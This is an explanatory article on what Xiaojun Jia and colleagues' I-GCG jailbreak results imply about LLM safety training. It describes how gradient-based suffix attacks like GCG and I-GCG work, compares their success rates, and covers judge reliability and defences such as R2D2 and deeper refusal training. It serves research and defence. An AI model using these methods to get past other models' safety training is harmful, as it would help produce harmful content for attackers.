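# What Xiaojun Jia's jailbreak results imply about the robustness of LLM safety training

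## What does a gradient-based attack test about a safety-trained model?

Safety training, which many papers call "alignment", is the fine-tuning that teaches a large language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to break into a house. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, much of it from the internet and some of it harmful, and then fine-tunes the model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and since 2023 researchers have also found many by automated search. A gradient-based attack is a search that uses the model's derivatives to choose which changes to the input to try.

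Xiaojun Jia, a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and seven coauthors released the gradient-based attack I-GCG in 2024. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that I-GCG made four open models comply with each of 50 harmful requests. The implications for safety training depend on what this kind of attack measures.

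### Average case and worst case

Safety-trained models mostly refuse direct requests for harmful content. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained version to none. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

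Those figures are average-case failure rates over a sample of plainly worded requests. A model has worst-case robustness for a given request only if no input that an attacker could send will get the harmful answer, and a sample of a few hundred inputs cannot establish that. Llama-2 reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are about 10<sup>45</sup> strings of ten tokens that someone could add to a request. A model may refuse all 330 plain requests and still comply when one of those strings is added. Developers had not prepared their models for such strings. They had mostly trained against tricks that people write by hand, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Two years later, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*,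 Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) still described safety training as ensuring safety in the average case but not against an attacker who actively tries to get round it.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons to look for a model's worst-case behaviour. One is to learn whether the model would withstand real attackers. The other is to learn how badly it can behave, even if nobody is likely to attack it, much as an engineer might test a self-driving car in situations that no real person would stage. Carlini and colleagues ran their experiments mainly for the second reason, without any particular attacker in mind.

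### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou and colleagues published GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, in July 2023. It leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds an adversarial suffix, a piece of text that an automated search has found. The search needs a number to improve. Many different answers to a harmful request would count as compliance, so there is no single text to aim at, and Zou and colleagues aimed instead at the first few words: an opening in which the model agrees to help. Call the request *q*, the suffix *s* and the opening *y*. The loss, which the search tries to make small, is

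$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid q, s),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with *y* after reading *q* and *s*. If that probability is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. If the opening is nearly certain, the loss is close to zero. Researchers still use GCG in this form: Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, chose it as the most representative attack of its type.

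Text is harder to optimise than an image because a search can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. It can only replace the token with another. GCG therefore computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix. It uses this to estimate roughly how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if substituted there. These estimates are unreliable for whole-token swaps, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

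Computing the derivatives means working backwards through the whole network, so the attacker needs the model's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so they can't compute the derivatives, although a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. Many other attacks don't need the weights. Of the five that Boreiko and colleagues compared, only GCG requires white-box access.

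Qi and colleagues suggest that a few opening words matter so much because, in the models they studied, safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. The safety-trained Llama-2 began with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. If a model's refusal depends mainly on its opening tokens, an attack that controls those tokens gets past most of the safety training.

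A model can produce the compliant opening that an attack aims for without going on to answer the request. Jia and colleagues give an example in which the model starts as the attack intends and then declines in the next sentence. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 responses to GCG attacks on four models and counted roughly 90% as failed attacks. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 seldom did and tended to follow the compliant opening with an incomplete or irrelevant answer. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals, but their failure rate stayed above 80%. Failures remained common even when Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves.

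Much of this apparent resistance came from a poor choice of target for the attack rather than from the models. When Zhu and colleagues chose better response openings for GCG to aim for, its success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%.

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, since nothing in the loss favours real sentences. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, set out to produce readable prompts. Their method starts from a jailbreak that somebody wrote by hand, has a language model generate variants, scores each variant with GCG's loss, recombines the best ones and repeats. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, but no derivatives. (A separate gradient-based method, *AutoDAN* (2023), has the same name and also aims at readable text.)

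The difference shows up in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained Llama-2, GCG's prompts averaged about 1,028 and AutoDAN's about 54, compared with 23 for the handwritten original. A filter that rejects surprising inputs cut GCG's success rate on that model from 45% to zero and left AutoDAN's at 61%. That comparison overstates the filter's effectiveness, because GCG had not been searching for text that would pass it. Boreiko and colleagues later restricted GCG to swaps that pass a similar filter, and its success rate on Llama-2-7B fell only from 36% to 24%. A filter also protects the system around the model without changing whether the model complies with a string that reaches it.

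### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a response judged harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs it with a baseline, the share of the same requests that get a harmful response without an attack. The baseline matters because models sometimes comply with plain requests, as GPT-4 did for 8% of them in Zou and colleagues' tests.

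An attack's measured success rate depends on how responses are judged harmful. The simplest judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GCG succeeded by that test on 97% of requests to Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, but on only 88% when a language model checked whether the responses actually answered the request. Zhu and colleagues found a much wider gap for Gemma-2, where existing automated judges gave success rates of up to nearly 40% and checking by hand gave a true rate of about 10%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) also finds that automated judges overestimate success compared with human judgement. One reason it gives is that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but answers badly.

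The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. For Google's PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of eight responses to a request complied, which generally gives a higher rate than checking one response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, with the same concept of harm, population of requests and conditions of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how such choices change the conclusions even within one benchmark. Published success rates for GCG, for example, are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues report 9% on Llama-3-8B with a safety instruction in front of every request, while Najmuldeen and Mousavi report 28% on a model built from Llama-3-8B with a different set-up.

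Most of the numbers in this literature come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues wrote to test GCG. The requests cover topics such as threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous advice. The original paper describes 500 of them, and the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) records that later updates brought the total to 520. Many are near-duplicates. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 slight variations on one question about building a bomb, and *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. Jia and colleagues removed duplicates and used 50 requests, which loses less variety than the drop from 520 suggests.

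*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-identical to another, and that they rely on overt phrases few real wrongdoers would use. Ten recent models complied with a mean of 3.86% of the requests as written, and 87.54% after Golchin and Wetter reworded them to remove the overt language while keeping the intent. A low compliance rate on AdvBench therefore shows that a model recognises blunt requests, but it is weak evidence about anything subtler. This matters less for a test of GCG, because the suffix leaves the blunt wording in place and the model complies anyway.

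### One model under weak and strong attacks

Zou and colleagues ran four automated search methods against the same two models on the same 100 AdvBench requests, with a separate search for each request. GBDA and PEZ are older methods that treat tokens as points in a continuous space and then convert the result back into text. AutoPrompt closely resembles GCG but considers swaps at only one position in each step.

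| Attack | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat would have seemed perfectly robust if it had been tested only with GBDA and PEZ, but GCG succeeded against the same weights on 56% of requests. GCG did even better when Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests at once. That suffix succeeded on 84 of 100 requests not used in the search.

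A model's worst-case failure rate is the share of requests for which at least one allowed input gets a harmful answer. An attack succeeds only when it finds such an input, so if the judge is accurate, its success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. A high success rate proves that failing inputs exist for most of the requests tested. A low one may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

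A month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tested whether low attack success rates meant that a model was robust or that the attacks were weak. The best attacks of the time made Vicuna produce toxic text at most 8% of the time. Carlini and colleagues built test problems on GPT-2, a small older model, and used brute force to confirm that each had a solution. The stronger of two attacks, ARCA, solved 11% of the problems, and GBDA solved 3%. Even with ten times as much text, ARCA solved only 31%. The attacks were too weak for their failure on Vicuna to count as evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack might break text-only models. Within weeks, GCG confirmed this by succeeding 99% of the time on Vicuna.

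The same pattern has recurred with newer models, and GCG is now sometimes the weaker attack. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-3-8B, while a different search succeeded on 95%. That search tries random changes and uses no gradients. It also wraps the request in a fixed text, which gives it a larger set of inputs to draw on.

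## What did Jia and coauthors find, and what did they conclude?

Before working on language models, Jia studied attacks on image models and defenses against them in a doctorate under Xiaochun Cao, a coauthor of the I-GCG paper. Several of Jia's papers from 2022 onwards are about adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them.

The I-GCG paper covers only attacks. Jia and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same central claim and more experiments.

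### The experiment

Jia and colleagues searched for a suffix separately for each of their 50 AdvBench requests. Each search ended when it found a suffix that worked or ran out of steps. They judged the responses in three stages. First, they discarded any response that contained a stock phrase of refusal. GPT-3.5 then decided whether each remaining response was a clear and substantial example of the harmful behaviour. Finally, people read the responses that had passed both checks.

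I-GCG changes three things about GCG: the response opening that the search targets, the number of tokens it can swap in one step, and the suffix it starts from. The main comparison tests I-GCG and earlier attacks on four models of about seven billion parameters each. Two of the earlier attacks, MAC and Probe-Sampling, are faster variants of GCG. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model writes and revises readable prompts, which requires only black-box access.

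| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| MAC | 100% | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Probe-Sampling | 100% | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 100% | 96% | 26% |
| PAIR | 94% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| TAP | 94% | 100% | 92% | 4% |
| I-GCG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three columns add little to what GCG had already shown. I-GCG succeeded on one more request than GCG on Vicuna, one more on Guanaco and four more on Mistral. Vicuna and Guanaco are also weak examples of safety training, since Jia and colleagues describe them as base models simply fine-tuned on collections of conversations.

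Meta had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat over several rounds on attacks that people wrote by hand, and it resisted every earlier method in the table better than the other models did. I-GCG still succeeded on all 50 requests, compared with 27 for GCG, 13 for AutoDAN and two for TAP.

I-GCG also raised the success rate on other models that had partly resisted GCG, from 58% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 62% to 100% on Gemma-1. Jia and colleagues also tested two models with 13 billion parameters, where the rate rose from 98% to 100% on Vicuna-13B and from 30% to 100% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The two Llama-2 models were equally vulnerable to I-GCG, although someone who had tested them only with GCG might have concluded that the larger one was safe on many more requests.

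The result doesn't depend on AdvBench either. Jia and colleagues drew 50 requests at random from each of two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and ran GCG and I-GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG succeeded on 34% of the HarmBench requests and 44% of the JailbreakBench requests, and I-GCG succeeded on all of them. They also report a 100% success rate for I-GCG on the tasks of a 2023 red-teaming competition, against 0.2% or less for the organisers' baseline attacks. Those baselines did not include GCG, so this comparison is less informative.

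### What the 54% had measured

Llama-2-7B-Chat had the same weights and safety training under both attacks. I-GCG's suffixes were also the same length as GCG's, so both methods searched the same set of strings. That set contained a working suffix for each of the 23 requests on which GCG failed. GCG's 54% success rate therefore measured how well it could search, and did not show that the model was safe on the other 46% of requests.

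The ablation, in which Jia and colleagues add the changes to GCG separately, supports this reading. All of its figures are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 54% |
| GCG with the new opening only | 82% |
| GCG with several swaps per step only | 72% |
| GCG with the new starting suffix only | 68% |
| GCG with the last two changes and the old opening | 92% |
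| I-GCG (all three changes) | 100% |

Of the three changes, the new opening has the largest effect on its own, at 28 percentage points. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that GCG had been using a poor target. But the fifth row matters more for interpreting the 54%. In that row, the attack still targets the original opening, and only its search is better. It succeeds on 46 requests, so at least 19 of GCG's 23 failures came from its search.

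GCG's score also varies on the same model. When Jia and colleagues varied one search setting, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat ranged from 42% to 54%. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures for GCG on AdvBench and Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, traced one such difference to a small formatting error in the implementation of GCG. Correcting it raised ordinary GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 63% to 91% on 100 HarmBench requests. (They counted a success if any suffix tried along the way worked, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 54%.) The GCG baseline in the I-GCG paper may have had a similar error. If so, I-GCG's three changes would explain less of the improvement, but the model would look no more robust, since its apparent resistance would have been partly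 due to a bug in the attack.

Some apparent resistance can also come from a model's style. Beyer and colleagues gave 25 models a harmless request and measured how likely each was to begin its answer with the standard opening that GCG optimizes for. The models differed widely, although they had no reason to refuse. Llama-3-8B was among the least likely to use that opening, so GCG may have struggled with Llama-3 partly because it was optimizing for a phrase that was unnatural for the model. This explains less about Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was among the most likely to use it.

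Llama-2-7B-Chat is still harder to attack than Vicuna. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 98% of requests to Vicuna. Researchers often use "robust" to mean hard to attack in this sense. Beyer and colleagues note that the field generally ranks models by how often existing attacks break them and how many steps that takes, rather than by true worst-case robustness. By that standard, Meta's safety training helped, because it made working suffixes harder to find. But it did not remove the inputs that make the model fail, at least for the requests that Jia and coauthors tried.

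### What the authors claim

Jia and colleagues don't make this argument themselves. They credit Llama-2-7B-Chat with "robust security alignment" in the same paragraph that reports I-GCG's success on it. They do say in the introduction that earlier research suggests the safeguards of safety-trained models are "vulnerable".

Jia and coauthors say that GCG's efficiency "remains unsatisfactory". They list as their contributions improvements to the attack and experiments showing that these work. Much of the paper is about how quickly the search reaches a low loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average number of steps fell from 510 to 55. In one appendix, they apply two of their three changes to a random search against a text-to-image system with a prompt filter, which raised the success rate from 57% to 83%. In the conclusion, they summarise the techniques and don't discuss safety training.

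Jia and coauthors attribute GCG's failures to the old target, which they say gives the search too little information to produce a real jailbreak. They don't explain why a model that has learned to refuse a request should comply when a string of near-gibberish follows it. If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues propose, the choice of opening should matter a great deal, and the ablation results are consistent with that. But Jia and coauthors did not design the ablation to test this explanation, and something other than shallow refusal could produce the same numbers.

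When Jia and colleagues ran GCG on different kinds of harmful request, the loss fell quickly for fraud and slowly for pornography on all four main models. Investigating this difference could have led to a finding about safety training. Perhaps developers had trained harder against some topics than others, or perhaps the base models had seen less of the relevant text. Jia and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but used the pattern to decide where a search should start.

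Jia and colleagues come closest to stating the work's purpose in their ethics statement, where they give the goal as "uncovering vulnerabilities in aligned LLMs" so that others can build better safeguards. They acknowledge there that their method could help people generate harmful text, and add that the models they attacked have public weights. In a short appendix, they test I-GCG on models with added defences and find much lower success rates in most cases, but they propose no defence of their own.

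### How far to trust the 100%

If the judging was correct, the 100% success rate means that I-GCG jailbroke the model on all 50 requests. Jia and colleagues chose one of the attack's settings by trying it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but this doesn't undermine the result, because a suffix that works shows a real failure of the model even if the attack was tuned to find it.

A claim about harmful requests in general is harder to support. Suppose I-GCG succeeds on a share *p* of all requests like these. The chance of seeing 50 successes in 50 is then $p^{50}$, and the exact 95% interval extends down to the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%:

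$$p^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.929.$$

So the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 93% to 100%. Beyer and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers should report such intervals but rarely do, and that test sets are too small for reliable comparisons. Some of the differences in the main table support the second point. For instance, MAC beat GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat by a single request.

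The criticism applies much less to the difference between GCG and I-GCG. For GCG's 27 successes in 50, the same kind of interval runs from about 39% to 68%, well below 93%. Beyer and colleagues themselves accept that a small set can be enough when the effect is large.

These intervals also assume that the requests are a random sample, but Jia and colleagues chose their 50 AdvBench requests as "representative". The requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench were drawn at random, which partly addresses this. Across all three sets, I-GCG succeeded on all 150 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the lower limit for its success rate is about 97.6%. That result still covers only the short, direct English requests that such benchmarks contain.

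A more serious worry is that some of the reported successes may be failures that the judge misclassified. I-GCG tries many suffixes for each request and stops at the first that the judge passes, so each try is another chance for an error to end the search. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one of 55 failed responses about 42% of the time. Beyer and colleagues make this point about all attacks that count the best of many attempts, and recommend checking the judge's positives by hand.

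Automated judges now look less reliable than they did when Jia and coauthors ran their experiments. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 responses to 11 kinds of jailbreak, none of which contained a stock refusal phrase. Human labelers found that only about 22% of the responses were complete answers to the harmful request. A check for refusal phrases, which is the first of the three stages in the I-GCG paper, would have counted all 330 as successes, so by itself it is very weak evidence that a jailbreak succeeded.

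The second stage, which uses GPT-3.5, is better but still unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing ways of judging responses and found accuracies from 29% to 81%. The one most like this stage gives a general-purpose model a set of instructions from HarmBench. With GPT-4o-mini, a newer and more capable model than GPT-3.5, it was right about 80% of the time overall, but only 53% of the responses it labeled as successful jailbreaks actually were.

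*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using 6,642 human labels on responses to five attacks, including GCG. The four judges it tests, all built or fine-tuned for the task, did only slightly better than chance on average. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GCG, one judge scored a harmful response above a harmless one only 64% of the time. The test was hard because it included only responses that another automated judge had already passed, which left out the easy cases where a model plainly refuses.

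People checked every response that GPT-3.5 had counted as a successful jailbreak. Without that check, these results would be a strong reason to doubt the 100%. Jia and colleagues describe the check in one sentence and don't say how many people took part, what standard they used or how often they overruled GPT-3.5. But the checkers would have had to miss 23 failures among 50 responses for I-GCG's true rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to be as low as GCG's 54%. A few mistakes are quite possible, but that many would be surprising.

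The judges could also have made errors on I-GCG that they did not make on GCG, because I-GCG's new opening becomes part of every response they score. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular automated judges on more than five million responses and found that the attack success rates they reported differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks. The ablation limits how much such errors could matter here, because I-GCG still reached 92% with the old opening.

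The standard of success is less clear than the count. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the original request, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counts partial compliance and doesn't require the information to be correct. Jia and coauthors print the beginnings of three successful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three are numbered lists of general advice, and the one about cracking passwords starts by explaining that an attacker can try every combination. The model certainly complied instead of refusing, but the success rate doesn't measure whether its answers would help anyone do harm.

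The choice of models also limits what can be concluded from the 100% success rate. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and those whose sizes the paper gives have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Developers have since had time to train against such attacks. Huang and colleagues ran 11 jailbreaks against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on the newer ones. The 11 didn't include GCG or I-GCG, so the decline may not extend to gradient-based attacks.

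## Is safety training itself weak, or only training that never met such attacks?

The 100% success rates for I-GCG all come from models with no defence beyond their original safety training. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues tested the attack against four added defences, and it succeeded less often. Its success rate was only 12% on a model trained against GCG. So perhaps suffix attacks only expose a gap in what most developers trained against, and wider training would close it.

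### I-GCG against added defences

Three of the defences leave the model's weights unchanged and add text to its input. Self-reminder surrounds the request with an instruction to answer responsibly. ICD adds examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. PAT adds text that an automated search has tuned to make attacks fail.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
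| GCG | 98% | 40% | 28% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| I-GCG | 100% | 74% | 22% | 18% |

Jia and colleagues don't name the model. It can't be Llama-2-7B-Chat with the setup from their main experiment, where GCG and AutoDAN succeeded far less often. The no-defence figures match those for Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the two models with the weakest safety training. If it was one of those, a short piece of added text protected the model against I-GCG far better than Meta's several rounds of safety training protected Llama-2.

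That would be surprising, and a more ordinary explanation is possible. Jia and colleagues don't say whether the search ran with the defensive text in place. If it didn't, they tuned the suffixes for a different input, and the low rates partly measure how easily a change in the surrounding text breaks a suffix. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a 60% success rate for I-GCG against PAT, and 86% against RPO, another defensive prompt tuned by automated search. It also reports how many search steps each defence required, which suggests that those searches did run with the defence in place. The paper's new attack reached 80% against PAT.

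Against ICD, GCG did slightly better than I-GCG, although both attacks search for the same kind of suffix. I-GCG must therefore have missed working suffixes for some requests, so its 22% success rate understates how often the defended model can fail.

The fourth defence changes the model itself. *HarmBench* introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training, and used it to turn the Mistral-7B base model into Zephyr-R2D2. GCG succeeded on 6% of requests to this model and I-GCG on 12%, a difference Jia and colleagues call a "significant advantage". If they used their usual 50 requests, those rates mean three successes and six. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about 49% of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap.

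I-GCG did far worse on Zephyr-R2D2 than on any of the models without added defences. Its six successes out of 50 give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24%, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 100%.

### What training against GCG achieves

Generating a single GCG suffix for a model of this size takes about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, according to *HarmBench*, which is too slow to repeat at every step of adversarial training. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 requests with suffixes attached. In each round, it briefly runs GCG on a few of them to adapt their suffixes to the current version of the model, then updates the model to resist them. It occasionally restarts part of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

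The update uses two losses. With *q*, *s* and *y* again standing for the request, the suffix and the compliant opening, and *r* for a fixed refusal, they are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(y \mid q, s)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid q, s).$$

Reducing the first loss makes the compliant opening less likely, and reducing the second makes the refusal more likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, is meant to keep the model useful.

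In *HarmBench*'s own tests, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to Zephyr-R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The loss in general ability was modest. Zephyr-R2D2 scored 6.0 on a benchmark of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. So a model trained against GCG resisted it much better than models whose developers had trained them on handwritten attacks.

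R2D2 reduced the success of every attack that *HarmBench* tried, but by less for PAIR and TAP, whose readable prompts are unlike GCG's. Both Llama-2 chat models were more robust than Zephyr-R2D2 when averaged over a larger set of attacks. *HarmBench* suggests that developers may need to train against several different kinds of attack at once.

The first loss may explain some of this. It penalises the particular opening that GCG aims at, and I-GCG's opening is a variation on the same one. A model could defeat both attacks by becoming very unlikely to start that way, even if it would still comply with a different opening. *HarmBench* found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model, which fits this explanation but would also happen if the model had become more robust in general. The results of the two suffix attacks don't show which explanation is right.

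### Why near-gibberish gets past a refusal

Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, also explain how it could end up so shallow. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *q* is a product,

$$p(h \mid q) = p(h_1 \mid q)\; p(h_{>1} \mid q, h_1),$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second can stay close to one, in which case the model will finish a harmful answer once something has made it start.

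Standard training does little to change the second factor. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. About half of the training responses began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, which taught the model to stop partway. When they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model completed it harmfully 51.5% of the time and the retrained one 2.9%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, with only a small loss of usefulness.

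The extra training made the model harder for GCG to attack even though it contained no adversarial suffixes. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how developers usually do safety training, and they can reduce it without anticipating the attack. The 19.0% may still greatly understate the remaining weakness, since ordinary GCG also missed many working suffixes on the original Llama-2.

Later work supports the idea that safety training can reach deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, and the models were better at resisting a harmful opening supplied by an attacker. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models retain a usable signal of harm well into a harmful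 answer. If someone inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, the model's internal state at those markers clearly separates harmful from harmless text. The model may have information that would support a refusal even while it complies.

GCG also seems to work through the markers before an answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) mostly studied the small model Gemma-2-2B. They took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the markers between the user's message and the answer, and nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking other paths from the suffix had much less effect. Copying the internal activity at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed.

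Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's state at the last marker. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared in some layers. This may explain why near-gibberish suffixes work, which Jia and colleagues leave open. If the decision to refuse depends on the model's state just before it answers, a suffix that suppresses the request's contribution to that state removes the basis for refusing. The request can still influence the model once it has begun to answer.

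On this account, a suffix does more than produce a compliant opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening, GCG suffixes still succeeded more often than a neutral suffix. This may explain why GCG still succeeded on about one request in five after Qi and colleagues' training, even though that training nearly eliminated harmful completions when the opening was supplied. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that starting the search from an existing jailbreak, as I-GCG does, gives the attack a head start in crowding out the request.

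They turned the finding into a defence by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers. On sets of GCG prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two percentage points or less. But they had found the suffixes before adding the defence, so the result doesn't show how well a new search would work against the defended models.

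### Do preference-trained models resist after all?

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) appears to contradict the I-GCG results. Meade and colleagues ran GCG against 13 open models and found that some were "extremely hard to jailbreak", even when the search ran directly on them. Most of the resistant models, including both Llama-2 chat models, were trained on preferences between answers. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, GCG's suffixes raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points. Jia and colleagues report success rates of 30% for GCG and 100% for I-GCG on the same model.

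The two studies searched for different things. Jia and colleagues looked for a separate suffix for each request, whereas Meade and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on 25 requests. Let *c*(*q*, *s*) be 1 if the model complies with request *q* when suffix *s* follows it, and 0 otherwise. Then for *n* requests,

$$\max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_q c(q,s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \max_s c(q,s).$$

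The left side is the largest share of requests that any single suffix works on, and the right side is the share of requests for which some suffix works. Every request could have a working suffix even if no suffix works on more than a few requests. Llama-2-13B-Chat could therefore resist shared suffixes and still fail on all 50 of Jia and colleagues' requests when each request gets its own suffix.

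In Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, a suffix that GCG had found for one request worked on an average of 35% of requests to Qwen2.5, 11% to Gemma-2 and 2% to Llama-3.1.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues' single suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded more often than their separate searches did. Luck probably accounts for some of the difference between their result and Meade and colleagues'. Two of Meade and colleagues' three searches on Llama-2-13B-Chat produced suffixes that worked on none of the 25 requests, so the average of four points comes entirely from the third. A study that ran only one search could have reported either no successes or the third search's result.

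Several other choices probably made Meade and colleagues' figures lower than Jia and colleagues'. Meade's team put a long safety instruction in front of each request to the Llama-2 models, and Jia's team doesn't mention using one. Meade's team also cut responses off at 64 tokens, which leaves less text for a judge to find harmful, and tested only the lowest-loss suffix from each search, while I-GCG stops at the first suffix that passes its judge. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

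Meade and colleagues say they aren't claiming that no working suffixes exist. Their results are better evidence of how hard such suffixes are to find, which varies greatly between models. Within 100 steps of the search, suffixes raised the rate of harmful responses by 40 points or more in several models whose only training in refusal was imitating example answers, but didn't raise it at all in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes found on other models also had almost no effect on the six preference-trained models in the main set.

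Meade and colleagues made one of the easily broken models by fine-tuning the Llama-2-7B base model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. This copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but it lacked most of the original's resistance to suffixes. Something in Meta's training had made successful suffixes harder to find, and a test with plain requests would not have detected that resistance.

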